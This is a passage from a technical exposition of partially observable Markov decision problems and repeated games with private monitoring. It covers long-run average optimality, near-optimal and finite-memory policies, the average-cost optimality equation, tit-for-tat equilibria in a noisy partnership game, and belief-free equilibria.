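With nonnegative rewards, the same equation shows only that μ earns at most V(b). The last term is the value she has yet to collect, and without discounting it need not shrink. In the commitment problem with a single prize, V = 1 at every belief before she commits. Waiting therefore satisfies the Bellman equation in every round, and she still has the whole prize to collect after any number of rounds. If she waits forever, she never collects it, whereas a player who postpones a loss forever avoids it.

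Under the long-run average, the sign of the payoffs does not affect whether an optimal policy exists. Subtracting a payoff between 0 and 1 from 1 turns it into a nonnegative cost without changing how policies rank. Never committing then has a cost of 1 in every round, and the problem still has no optimal policy.

### A decision the player can reverse

In the engage-or-stay-out game, total payoffs don't distinguish between sensible policies, because the expected total is infinite under any policy that gives the player some chance of staying with a trustworthy partner for ever and leaves an untrustworthy one after a finite expected time. The long-run average is more informative. If the player knew her partner's type, she would earn an average of 0.6 per round with a trustworthy partner and 0 with an untrustworthy one, so no policy can earn more than 0.6b from an initial belief b. As in the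 discounted game, a player who starts from even odds and quits when failures lead by k keeps a trustworthy partner with probability 1 − 4⁻ᵏ and always leaves an untrustworthy one. Her average is therefore 0.6b(1 − 4⁻ᵏ), which approaches 0.6b as k grows. The same policies come arbitrarily close to 0.6b from any other initial belief, so the supremum is 0.6b.

No deterministic stationary policy attains an average of 0.6b when b is strictly between 0 and 1. Such a policy fixes one action for each belief. If the policy has her stay out at some belief she can reach, a finite run of results leads to that belief with positive probability when her partner is trustworthy. She then stays out forever, because her belief no longer changes, and forgoes 0.6 per round. If there is no such belief, she always engages, and she loses 0.6 per round when her partner is untrustworthy. In both cases her average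 is below 0.6b.

A stationary policy that randomises can achieve an expected long-run average payoff of exactly 0.6b. Under this policy, she engages in each round with probability equal to her current belief that the partner is trustworthy. This probability is never zero and does not change while she stays out, so she is certain to engage infinitely often with either type, and her belief tends to the truth. With a trustworthy partner, her belief and the share of rounds in which she engages both tend to 1, so her average payoff tends to 0.6. With an untrustworthy partner, both tend to 0, and so does her average loss.

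She can avoid randomising by using a deterministic policy that depends on the round number and is therefore not stationary. For example, she could engage whenever her belief is at least 1/2, and otherwise only in rounds whose number is a power of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8, ...). There are infinitely many of these rounds, so with a trustworthy partner she eventually returns to engaging in every round. But they become so rare that her average loss per round to an untrustworthy partner tends to zero.

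Staying out is reversible here, unlike in the commitment problem. The player can act on an imperfect belief and correct the mistake later, and the rounds she wastes in the meantime do not affect her long-run average payoff, even if there are many of them. Suppose she starts from even odds, engages with probability b and meets a trustworthy partner. The probability that failures ever outnumber successes by k is 4⁻ᵏ, and when they do, she stays out for 4ᵏ rounds on average before trying again. Each k therefore adds at least one round to the expected time she spends outside, which is infinite as a result, although the actual time is always finite.

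She could instead engage with probability 1/(1 + k) when failures outnumber successes by k, and always engage otherwise. She would then stay out for only 0.74 rounds on average with a trustworthy partner, but with an untrustworthy one she would typically lose about 110 in the first 10,000 rounds, compared with about 7 under the first rule. Both rules are optimal for the long-run average. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2026) calls the average criterion "often too asymptotic", which is a reason to choose among average-optimal policies by their more immediate losses.

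### Near-optimal policies in finite problems

In both games the player can come as close to the supremum as she likes. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* that this is true of every POMDP with finitely many states, actions and signals. They showed that the best average payoff over n rounds converges, as n grows, to the same number as the best discounted payoff multiplied by 1 − γ, as γ approaches 1. For every ε > 0, a single policy comes within ε of the optimum for every sufficiently long horizon and every γ sufficiently close to 1. In the commitment problem, one such policy is to commit once the lead is large enough.

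The theorem depends on small differences in initial belief causing only small differences in value, however long the horizon. If a player uses the same strategy from two initial beliefs, her expected average payoffs differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the beliefs assign to each state. Fully observed problems with infinitely many states need not have this property, and Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example by Lehrer and Sorin in which the two limits exist but differ.

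A policy within ε of the optimum for one value of ε may not be for a smaller value. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether there is always a single policy that is within ε of the optimum for every ε. In the commitment problem there is none, because such a policy would need a long-run average payoff of 1, which no policy achieves.

Their own example has a different outcome. A player who receives no signals starts in a bad state. One action moves her to a good state with probability 1/2 but earns nothing, and the other earns 1 if she is in the good state. She can never be certain that she has moved. No policy is optimal for all γ near 1, because if she ever collects before attempting to move again, she would do better to swap the order of the two actions, and if she only attempts to move, she earns nothing. Yet she attains a long-run average of 1 by attempting to move infinitely often, at increasingly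 rare dates. A stationary policy that attempts to move with a probability that shrinks as she becomes more confident she has moved does equally well. Each attempt gives up only that round's payoff, so like the player who returns to her partner, she can keep correcting a possible mistake.

The same pattern can occur without hidden information. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) gives a fully observed example with states 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i the player may stay and earn 1 − 1/i, or move to state i + 1 and earn nothing. A deterministic stationary policy either moves forever and earns an average of 0, or settles in some state i and earns an average of 1 − 1/i. A policy that uses history can attain an average of 1 by staying longer in each successive state.

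Rosenberg and colleagues constructed near-optimal policies that randomise, and left open whether deterministic ones always exist. Venel and Ziliotto (2015), in *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that they do. They also showed that the player can always come within ε of the value even if each play is scored by the lower limit of its running average. This is a stronger result because a policy can have a high expected average at every date and still go through very bad periods. In their example, the player chooses between payoffs of 0 and 1 at a sequence of dates and keeps each choice until the next date. Each interval is far longer than all the earlier ones together, and she chooses 0 with a small probability ε/2. Her expected average is always close to 1, but she is certain to choose 0 infinitely often, and each time her running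 average falls almost to 0.

Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) describe the main step of that proof in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*. From any initial belief, the player can use finitely many rounds to bring her belief close, with high probability, to one from which an optimal policy exists. Under that policy, the running average converges to a number that depends only on the hidden state at the start. She then follows the policy as if she had reached that belief exactly. In the commitment problem, the beliefs with an optimal policy are certainty of left and certainty of right. She can get as close to them as she likes but never reach them, so she always loses a little.

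Chatterjee and colleagues used this step to prove that there is always a near-optimal policy with finite memory, meaning one that a finite automaton can carry out. This does not follow from the belief reduction, because a belief can take infinitely many values and may need ever more memory to compute. Their policy divides time into long blocks. Between blocks it remembers only which hidden states are now possible for each group of initial states that had the same long-run payoff, and there are finitely many such records. For the commitment problem, a counter that runs from −5 to 5 is enough to get within 0.001 of the supremum.

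Remembering only which hidden states are possible is not enough. Suppose the state alternates between 1 and 2 every round, starting in state 1 with probability 1/4, and the player has to guess it each round without signals. Both states are always possible, so a player who remembers only that has to make the same guess every time and is right half the time. If she also remembers whether the round is odd or even, she can be right with probability 3/4.

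Remembering a fixed number of recent rounds is not always enough either. In a five-state example from the same paper, the first signal tells the player which of two subsystems she is in. The subsystems call for different actions, but later signals can be the same in both for arbitrarily long periods. The value is 5/6, but a player who eventually forgets the first signal can earn at most 1/2.

None of this guarantees a near-optimal policy that depends only on the current belief. Chatterjee and colleagues note that Rosenberg and colleagues had shown that one always exists when there are no signals, but that it was not known whether this holds in general.

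Finite memory also lets a program compute lower bounds that converge to the value, by evaluating every finite automaton in turn. But the program cannot tell in general how close its bound is, because no algorithm can approximate the long-run average value of every finite POMDP. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, found an algorithm for problems in which every move has some chance of revealing the new state exactly. It takes exponential time, which they show is unavoidable in the worst case. Their method turns the long-run average into a commitment problem, in which the player may stop and take a single bet whenever she learns the state. Her chance of winning the bet equals the best average she could secure from that state by staying within a suitable set of possible states.

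### The average-cost optimality equation

To prove that an optimal policy exists, and not only near-optimal ones, theorists usually look for a counterpart of the Bellman equation. The *average-cost optimality equation*, written here for payoffs, asks for a number w and a function u on beliefs such that

w + u(b) = max_a { ρ(b, a) + Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) u(τ(b, a, o)) }.

As before, ρ(b, a) is the expected payoff of the present round and τ(b, a, o) is the next belief. The average payoff per round is w. The function u is the *relative value*, and u(b) − u(b′) is how much more she can expect in total if she starts from b instead of b′.

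Suppose the equation has a solution. Applying it n times shows that no policy's expected payoff over n rounds can exceed

nw + u(b) − (expected value of u at the belief reached by then).

A policy that always takes a maximising action earns exactly this amount. Dividing the total by n makes the last two terms go to zero as n grows, if the expected value of u grows more slowly than n under every policy. The maximising policy is then optimal, and w is the value from every initial belief. Kara and Yüksel state this growth condition explicitly, and it can't be left out.

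The *vanishing discount* method derives a solution from discounted problems. Let V_γ be the discounted value, choose a reference belief b₀ and define u_γ(b) = V_γ(b) − V_γ(b₀). Subtracting γV_γ(b₀) from both sides of the Bellman equation gives

(1 − γ)V_γ(b₀) + u_γ(b) = max_a { ρ(b, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) u_γ(τ(b, a, o)) }.

This resembles the average-cost equation. If the functions u_γ and their steepness stay bounded as γ approaches 1, then along some sequence of such γ, u_γ converges to a function u, the first term converges to a number w, and u and w solve the average-cost equation.

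With a partner of unknown trustworthiness, u_γ does not stay bounded as γ approaches 1, because the value is 0.6/(1 − γ) if the partner is known to be trustworthy and 0 if the partner is known to be untrustworthy. The equation could not help anyway, because it needs the same number w for every initial belief, and the best average, 0.6b, depends on the initial belief b.

For fully observed problems with finitely many states and actions, Feinberg gives a version with two equations in which the average may depend on the starting state. The average w(b) must equal the best expected average after the next signal, and w(b) replaces w in the equation above. In the finite case, a policy whose actions satisfy both equations always exists and is optimal. The partner game has infinitely many beliefs, and there the two equations can mislead. They have the solution

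w(b) = 0.6b, u(b) = (1 − b) log₄[(1 − b)/b].

Engaging yields 0.6(2b − 1) now, which is 0.6(1 − b) less than the average w(b), but it raises the expected value of u by exactly the same amount. Staying out yields nothing and leaves u unchanged, so it falls short of w(b) by 0.6b. Engaging is therefore the maximising action at every belief strictly between 0 and 1, and a player who followed the equations would engage for ever with an untrustworthy partner, losing 0.6 per round. The growth condition rules this solution out because, with such a partner, u rises by about 0.6 per round, as fast as her losses accumulate.

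### Two conditions for an optimal policy

Theorem 3.2 in Kara and Yüksel's review gives two sets of conditions under which an optimal policy exists for the average criterion. The first comes from Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, in *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs*, who assume a compact state space and costs that don't change too steeply with the state. The main requirement is

K₂ = αD(3 − 2δ)/2 < 1.

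D is the largest distance between two hidden states. α limits how much the probabilities of the next state can change per unit of distance between present states. δ is the smallest overlap between the signals that two different states produce. It is 1 if the signals carry no information and 0 if some two states never produce the same signal.

If K₂ is below 1, any two different beliefs move closer together at each step, in a suitable average sense, so the influence of the initial belief fades. In the discounted problem, the slope of V_γ is at most K₁/(1 − γK₂), where K₁ is the largest slope of the cost. This bound stays finite as γ approaches 1, so the vanishing discount method applies. An optimal stationary policy then exists, and the best long-run average is the same from every initial belief.

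Demirci and colleagues apply the condition to a problem with four states, two signals and two actions. In this problem, αD = 1, so the condition holds if δ is above 1/2. If αD were below 2/3, the condition would hold for any signals. More informative signals make the condition harder to satisfy because they can move two beliefs further apart.

A hidden type that never changes always violates the condition. Demirci and colleagues use a measure that puts two probability distributions at distance 2 when they have no outcome in common. Two permanent types lead to two different next states with certainty, so αD is at least 2 and K₂ is at least 3 − 2δ, which is never below 1. The condition may hold if the partner's type can change. Suppose the type switches with probability s after each round, where s is at most 1/2. Before each round the player sees a signal of the current type that is right with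 probability 0.8, and she learns nothing else. Then δ = 0.4 and K₂ = 2.2(1 − 2s), which is below 1 if s is above about 0.27. For smaller positive s the condition fails, but the initial belief still loses its influence in this example, though more slowly, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The second set of conditions in Theorem 3.2 is much less demanding. The cost must be bounded and continuous, the set of actions must be compact, and the belief MDP must be weakly continuous, which means roughly that small changes in belief or action have small effects on the distribution of the next belief. Every finite POMDP meets these conditions, including the commitment problem, which has no optimal policy from even odds. This does not contradict the theorem because, according to a footnote, the policy may be optimal only for some initial conditions.

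Yüksel (2023), in *Another Look at Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, explains where the restriction comes from. Instead of solving the optimality equation, the proof considers probability distributions over beliefs and actions that stay the same from one round to the next, and picks one with the highest average payoff. The corresponding policy is optimal for a player whose beliefs already follow that distribution, but beliefs that start elsewhere may never come to follow it. In the commitment problem, the best such distribution puts all its weight on having committed successfully. A player who has already done so earns 1 per round, as does one who is certain of the opponent's side and commits at once. The theorem gives no guarantee for a player who starts from even odds.

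Yüksel also proposes avoiding the restriction by using the whole past as the state instead of the belief. Under additional conditions on how the influence of the initial belief fades, the initial distribution can then be chosen more freely, and under a further condition the player attains the optimal average starting from that distribution.

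## Tit-for-tat when each player sees only a private, noisy signal

In the partner and commitment games, the hidden fact never changes. In a repeated game with *private monitoring*, each player gets a noisy signal of the other's actions that the other does not see. The hidden state is then the opponent's memory, which changes every round, partly in response to the player's actions. If the player discounts future payoffs and the opponent's memory has finitely many states, the player has an optimal policy, but it is much harder to tell whether a simple strategy such as tit-for-tat is optimal.

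Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, answer this for a partnership game from Mailath and Morris. In each round, two partners secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect. One can think of them as having a joint project that succeeds with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.55 if only one does and 0.3 if neither does. Neither partner sees the project's result. Each privately receives a good or bad outcome, which is wrong about the project with probability e = 0.025, independently of whether the other partner's is wrong. A good outcome pays 1, cooperating costs 0.4 and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

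In a single round, each partner expects a payoff of 0.48 if both cooperate and 0.31 if both defect. A lone defector expects 0.55 and a lone cooperator 0.15, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat here means cooperating after a good outcome and defecting after a bad one.

### No shared record

If e were zero, both partners would always see the same outcome, and each would know the other's next move. When e is positive, a partner who sees a bad outcome can't be sure that the other saw one too.

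After t rounds, a partner has one of 4ᵗ possible private histories of actions and outcomes, more than a million after ten rounds. To test a strategy directly, she would have to work out, for each history, what the other partner has probably seen. Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains that these inferences quickly become complicated even for simple strategies, because each player's plans depend on signals that the other never observes.

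Players who share some information can use it to form a public belief. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses such a belief as the state of a game. The two partners here have no common signals from which to form one.

The problem becomes much smaller if the opponent plays a known finite automaton. Tit-for-tat has two states, R (reward) and P (punish). The opponent cooperates in R and defects in P. His history affects his future play only through his current state, so the other player needs only the probability b that he is in R to find her best response. Phelan and Skrzypacz credit this point to Mailath and Morris.

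He will be in R next round if his outcome this round is good. The probability that she sees a bad outcome while he sees a good one is e(1 − e) = 0.0244, whatever the two of them do. If she cooperates and sees a bad outcome, Bayes' rule therefore gives

b′ = 0.0244 / (0.4525 − 0.3325b),

where the denominator is her probability of a bad outcome. The other cases are similar, and in all of them b′ rises with b.

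| Her action | Her outcome | New belief if b was 0 | New belief if b was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | good | 0.955 | 0.972 |
| Defect | good | 0.921 | 0.955 |
| Cooperate | bad | 0.054 | 0.203 |
| Defect | bad | 0.035 | 0.054 |

Her latest outcome matters far more than anything before it, because it reflects the same project as his latest outcome, which is the only one he reacts to.

### When cooperating is worth its cost

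Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if it is an optimal policy in the POMDP a player faces when her opponent plays tit-for-tat. She has infinitely many alternative policies, but by the *one-shot deviation principle*, tit-for-tat is optimal if, at every belief she can reach, she can't gain by changing her action once and then returning to tit-for-tat.

To see why, suppose some other policy earned more than tit-for-tat. Then, because of discounting, some policy that departs from tit-for-tat in only finitely many rounds would also earn more. If a single departure never raises her payoff, she can drop the departure in the last round where one may occur without loss, then the one before it, and so on until she is back at tit-for-tat. This policy therefore earns no more than tit-for-tat, which is a contradiction.

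In the partnership game, the check reduces to a single number. Let Δ be how much more a partner expects in total when both are in R than when both are in P. If both cooperate instead of defecting, each partner's chance of a good outcome rises by 0.57 and each pays the cost c. The same 0.57 is the increase in the chance that both are in R next round instead of both in P, since the chance of a mismatch is fixed. Hence

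Δ = 0.57 − c + 0.9 × 0.57 × Δ,

which gives Δ = (0.57 − c)/0.487, or 0.349 at c = 0.4.

If she alone switches from defecting to cooperating, a good outcome becomes more likely by 0.2375 + 0.095b. This is worth 1 per unit of probability now and γΔ later, so she should cooperate if

(0.2375 + 0.095b)(1 + 0.9Δ) ≥ c.

At c = 0.4, the condition is b ≥ 0.704. Tit-for-tat therefore passes if b is always at least 0.704 after a good outcome and at most 0.704 after a bad one.

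### Why the extreme beliefs are enough

Phelan and Skrzypacz use sets to find the beliefs she can reach. For each state ω of her own automaton, let M(ω) be a set of beliefs she might hold in that state. Their operator T maps these sets to new ones. The set T(M)(ω′) contains every belief that Bayes' rule produces from a belief in some M(ω), after an action and a signal that take her automaton from ω to ω′. It also contains all mixtures of these beliefs, so it is convex.

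Suppose she starts by allowing every belief between 0 and 1 in both states. One application of T leaves [0.921, 0.972] for R and [0.035, 0.203] for P, which are the extremes in the table above. A second application gives [0.923, 0.972] for R and [0.036, 0.189] for P, and further applications don't change the first three decimals.

It is enough to check the ends of these intervals, because her gain from a one-shot deviation is linear in b and cannot be positive in between if it is not positive at either end. The ends are also easy to compute, because Bayes' rule turns a mixture of two beliefs into a mixture of their updates, though with different weights. The extreme points of the new sets therefore always come from extreme points of the old ones. The same holds for automata with more states, where the sets are polygons or their higher-dimensional counterparts.

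The check is also necessary, because some private history brings her arbitrarily close to each extreme belief. If the strategy fails at an extreme, it therefore fails after some history. In this game, she can approach all four extremes while following tit-for-tat. A long run of good outcomes moves b toward 0.972, and a bad outcome then lowers it to about 0.189. A long run of bad outcomes moves b toward 0.036, and a good outcome then raises it to about 0.923.

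| Cost | Signal error | Cooperate if b is at least | Range of b after a good outcome | Range of b after a bad outcome | Equilibrium if both start in R | Equilibrium if both start in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.704 | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.036 to 0.189 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.918 | 0.883 to 0.955 | 0.057 to 0.262 | no | no |
| 0.357 | 0.025 | 0.196 | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.036 to 0.189 | no | yes |

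The ranges are those that T settles on in the long run. Early beliefs may lie outside them, which matters in the last row.

At an error of 0.04, tit-for-tat fails because she is too reluctant to return to cooperation. Errors interrupt cooperation more often, so Δ falls to 0.302 and she needs more confidence before cooperating is worthwhile. After a long run of bad outcomes, a good one raises b only to 0.883, which is too low, so she prefers to keep defecting. By the formulas above, tit-for-tat stops being an equilibrium at an error of about 0.038.

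Tit-for-tat is no longer optimal, but it is still ε-optimal for a small ε. The best one-shot deviation at b = 0.883 gains about 0.004. Therefore, if both players start in R, no policy can improve on tit-for-tat by more than 0.004/(1 − 0.9) = 0.04 in total, while tit-for-tat itself earns more than 4.

### Too much certainty at the start

When cooperating costs 0.357 instead of 0.4, she is willing to cooperate whenever her belief b is above 0.196. She may now refuse to punish a bad outcome. In the long run, b never exceeds 0.189 after a bad outcome, so she does punish. But if both partners are known to start in R, b is 1 in the first round, and a bad outcome lowers it only to 0.203. She then prefers to cooperate, although tit-for-tat requires her to defect.

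A bad outcome is weaker evidence about his next move when she is certain that he cooperated. Both partners cooperated, so the project probably went well, and there is a fair chance that she saw a bad outcome by error and he saw a good one. If she thinks he might have defected, a bad outcome also makes it more likely that he did and that the project failed, in which case he probably saw a bad outcome too. Even a belief of 0.964 instead of 1 is enough to make this difference, because a bad outcome then lowers it to 0.185.

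This is the only history after which tit-for-tat fails when both start in R. After one good outcome, b is down to 0.972, and any later bad outcome takes it below 0.196. If both start in P, she never becomes too certain that he is cooperating, so tit-for-tat remains an equilibrium. Phelan and Skrzypacz note that this is the worst way to start a tit-for-tat equilibrium, since both partners begin by defecting.

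A lottery over starting states can do better. Suppose a mediator starts both partners in R with probability 0.8, both in P with probability 0.14, and each partner alone in R with probability 0.03, and tells each partner only their own state. A partner who starts in R then believes with probability 0.8/0.83 = 0.964 that the other does too, and tit-for-tat is again optimal. The result is a *correlated sequential equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is optimal after every private history, given a starting lottery.

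Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that if any starting lottery works for a pair of automata, so does one that starts the game as if it had already been running for a long time. With an error of 0.025, the long-run probabilities are 0.691 for both automata in R, 0.260 for both in P and 0.024 for each mismatch. The probabilities they print, with 0.038 for each mismatch, are for an error of 0.04, but this mistake doesn't affect their conclusion.

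The failure at a cost of 0.357 is also very small, since she would gain less than 0.001 by cooperating after that first bad outcome. Tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium for costs between about 0.356 and 0.417, and starting both players in R rules out only those below about 0.358.

Being certain of the other player's first action is a bigger problem when each player gets a signal of the other's action, with independent errors, than when both get signals about a common project. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) studies a version of grim trigger in which a player starts punishing after her first bad signal. Suppose each signal is wrong with probability 0.05, and a player is certain that her opponent starts by cooperating. If her first signal is bad, it must be an error, and she learns nothing from it about what he saw.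 She still believes he is cooperating with probability 0.95, just as she would after a good signal, so she has no reason to start punishing.

One remedy is for both players to randomise in the first round. Suppose each starts by cooperating with probability 0.8. If a player's first signal is bad, her belief that the other is still cooperating falls to 0.17. If she sees only good signals, her belief rises towards 0.947, and a bad signal would then lower it to 0.46. With a suitable discount factor, 0.8 is also the belief at which she is indifferent between cooperating until she sees a bad signal and defecting for ever. She then wants to follow the strategy, which is to cooperate after every good signal and defect for ever after a bad one. Starting with certain cooperation can work only if the two players' errors are sufficiently positively correlated.

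### Price wars

The same method applies to firms that see their own sales but not each other's prices. In Phelan and Skrzypacz's version, two firms set prices between 0 and 4. There are normally five customers, most of whom buy from the cheaper firm. If there were always five, each firm could work out the other's sales from its own, and the two would have a shared record. Monitoring is private because there is a small chance of some other number of customers.

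Suppose each firm charges 4, but charges 0 for one round after selling to no customers or to all five. With a unit cost of 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5 per cent chance that a customer picks the more expensive firm, this can be an equilibrium as long as the number of customers differs from five at most 4 per cent of the time. At 4 per cent, it is an equilibrium only if the starting prices are random. If both firms are certain to start at 4, a firm that deviates by charging 0 and sells to only one customer concludes that there was probably only one customer, and that its rival therefore sold nothing and will charge 0 in the next round. The firm then no longer wants to return to 4.

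With a unit cost of zero, one round at a price of 0 is too mild a punishment, so the price war must last at least two rounds, which requires much closer coordination. If a customer picks the more expensive firm one time in ten, the probability that the number of customers differs from five must be below four in ten million. If customers are more predictable and do so only one time in twenty, the limit is four in a billion. Above these limits, a firm may reach the second round of a war while thinking it equally likely that its rival is also in the second round or is already charging the high price.

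Taking turns to undercut fails for another reason. A firm that charges the same price and makes the same sales round after round ends up with the same belief whichever state it began in. But under this strategy, the same string of sales can leave the firm in different states, which prescribe different prices. Those prices are not both optimal at the same belief. An automaton may thus preserve a distinction that no longer affects the player's belief.

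### Checking automata with a POMDP solver

The one-shot check tests whether a player would return to her automaton even after she has departed from it, which can be too strict. Phelan and Skrzypacz acknowledge that when an automaton fails, another may pass that prescribes the same conduct for players who never deviate. Kandori and Obara dealt with this in a 2010 working paper by requiring players to follow their automata only as long as they have not deviated. After her own deviation, a player may do whatever is optimal given her belief. She still expects her opponent to follow his automaton, so her problem remains a POMDP over that automaton's finitely many states.

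*Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2012) implements this idea as a program. The program takes a game and an automaton, builds the POMDP that an opponent faces when playing against the automaton, and uses a standard solver to check whether the automaton is a best response to itself.

They applied it to a prisoner's dilemma with *nearly perfect* monitoring, in which each player is very likely to see the other's action correctly. With two actions, two signals and three states, there are 2³ × 3⁶ = 5,832 automata, since each state needs one action and, for each signal, a next state. The program checked all of them. After they removed duplicates, only eleven could be equilibria over a reasonably wide range of signal parameters, and only one of these was more efficient than grim trigger.

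That automaton is *two-period mutual punishment*. It cooperates until it receives a bad signal, then defects until it has received two bad signals in a row, and then cooperates again. Suppose both players use it and one wrongly sees a defection. She defects in the next round while he still cooperates. He sees her defection and begins to punish, while she sees his cooperation and has to start her count again. After two rounds of mutual defection, both return to cooperation, so the error disrupts three rounds in total. The same error soon leads to permanent defection under grim trigger, while under tit-for-tat the players take turns defecting until another error occurs.

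A strategy called Pavlov would restore cooperation faster because it requires only one round of mutual defection, but Joe and colleagues found that it is too forgiving to be an equilibrium at their payoffs. Against a player who always defects, Pavlov cooperates every second round, while two-period mutual punishment cooperates only about every third.

The ranking depends on how the signals are related. Joe and colleagues report that tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium and mutual punishment cannot when monitoring is *almost public*, meaning that the players nearly always receive the same signal. The partnership game has almost-public monitoring because both outcomes come from the same project. Their search also covers only symmetric equilibria in which the automata don't randomise.

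### Making the belief irrelevant

Another approach is to choose strategies against which the player's belief doesn't matter. In a *belief-free equilibrium*, each player's continuation strategy is a best response whatever the opponent's private history has been. Heller explains in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (2017) that the strategy would still be a best response if the player secretly learned what the opponent had seen.

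Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that if players are patient enough and their signals accurate enough, equilibria with randomising finite automata can attain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than she could secure alone. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, describe a two-state automaton of this kind that resembles a forgiving tit-for-tat.

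Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Each signal is correct with probability 0.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The opponent cooperates in state R and defects in state P. He moves from R to P with probability 0.079 after a bad signal, and from P to R with the same probability after a good signal. Otherwise he stays in the same state.

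If he is in R, defecting gains her 0.5 in the present round. It also raises his chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.9, and so his chance of moving to P by 0.8 × 0.079 = 0.063. Having him in R instead of P is worth 8.75 in total to her, so the expected loss is 0.063 × 0.9 × 8.75 = 0.5, exactly what she gains. The same calculation makes her indifferent when he is in P. Her value, as an average per round, is therefore

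V(b) = 0.0625 + 0.875b,

whatever she does. Every policy is a best response, including using the same automaton herself. Because this value is a single straight line, information about his state is worth nothing to her.

The indifference lowers the players' payoffs. By Iwasaki and colleagues' formula, two players who start in R earn 0.9375 per round in this example, and more patience doesn't raise this number. More accurate signals do, and Iwasaki and colleagues show that linking enough markets can too. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, found that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free strategies cannot support a folk theorem even as the noise vanishes, so some payoffs remain out of reach.

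Kandori proposed a compromise, the *weakly belief-free* equilibrium, in which a player needs correct beliefs about the opponent's latest signal but doesn't need to know his history up to his latest action. Phelan and Skrzypacz explain the difference using the operator T. A belief-free equilibrium must pass the test at all beliefs, while a weakly belief-free one must pass only at the initial beliefs and those that remain after one application of T. Tit-for-tat in the partnership game passes this weaker test when the cost is 0.4, since [0.921, 0.972] and [0.035, 0.203] lie on the correct sides of 0.704. When the cost is 0.357, it fails because 0.203 exceeds 0.196. In one prisoner's dilemma, Kandori found a weakly belief-free equilibrium that is more efficient than any belief-free equilibrium and in which each action is strictly best.

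### How fragile is indifference?

A player who is indifferent among all policies has no reason to choose the one that keeps her opponent indifferent. Heller makes this objection precise by considering a large population in which a few players experiment. In the example above, someone who always defects earns 0.9375 against the forgiving automaton, as much as the automaton earns against itself. Against a defector, another defector earns 0, but the automaton earns −0.31 because it starts by cooperating and keeps returning to cooperation after false good signals. Once any defectors appear, they therefore do better than the automaton and spread.

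Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it just repeats equilibria of the one-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria also fail a much weaker test of stability, as do the randomised trigger strategies that Bhaskar and Obara construct. Experimental evidence also counts against belief-free equilibria. Heller cites a study by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which subjects retaliated more severely when signals were more accurate, whereas in the example, raising the accuracy from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the required probability of retaliation from 0.079 to 0.065.

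Kandori mentions an objection by Bhaskar that small private variations in payoffs may also destroy the indifference. Small changes in the discount factor have a similar effect. If the opponent's automaton stays the same, the player in the example should always cooperate when γ is slightly above 0.9 and always defect when it is slightly below.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, therefore look for equilibria that, like Blackwell-optimal policies, remain optimal for all discount factors above some level. They prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, if the players' signals are independent given their actions and every signal is always possible, the players defect forever in every such equilibrium. With independent signals and no randomisation, a player learns nothing from her signal about what her opponent saw, as in Bhaskar and Obara's game with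 a certain start. She can't tell whether he is about to punish or reward her, so she is willing to react to her signal only if she is indifferent between actions, and that indifference can't hold at every high discount factor.

This result does not apply to tit-for-tat in the partnership game, because the game's signals are correlated. At a cost of 0.4 and an error of 0.025, the belief at which a player should start cooperating falls from 0.704 at γ = 0.9 to 0.518 as γ approaches 1. It stays well inside the gap between 0.203 and 0.923, so tit-for-tat remains an equilibrium at every γ of 0.9 or above. She also strictly prefers the prescribed action at every belief she reaches, and Heller notes that such strict incentives imply evolutionary stability.

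It is less clear whether strict incentives also protect an equilibrium against small changes in the signals. Phelan and Skrzypacz expect them to, since a player's reachable beliefs and payoffs would change only slightly. But Heller cites a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring structure. The two claims presumably concern different kinds of change. Heller combines Sugaya and Takahashi's result with his own and suggests that permanent defection is the only outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust both to changes in monitoring and to experimenting opponents.

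## Probing an opponent when actions and signals are continuous

When a player has finitely many actions, discounting guarantees that she has a best response, even against an opponent who remembers everything. If she can choose from a continuous range of actions, she may have no best response despite discounting, even in a game that lasts two rounds.

Suppose an opponent either copies the player's move (θ = 1) or ignores it (θ = 0), with equal probability. In the first round she chooses a number a between 0 and 1, which reduces her payoff by a, and he replies with y = aθ. In the second round she guesses his type and receives 1 if she is right. Her first move is a probe, since its only benefit is that his reply can reveal his type.

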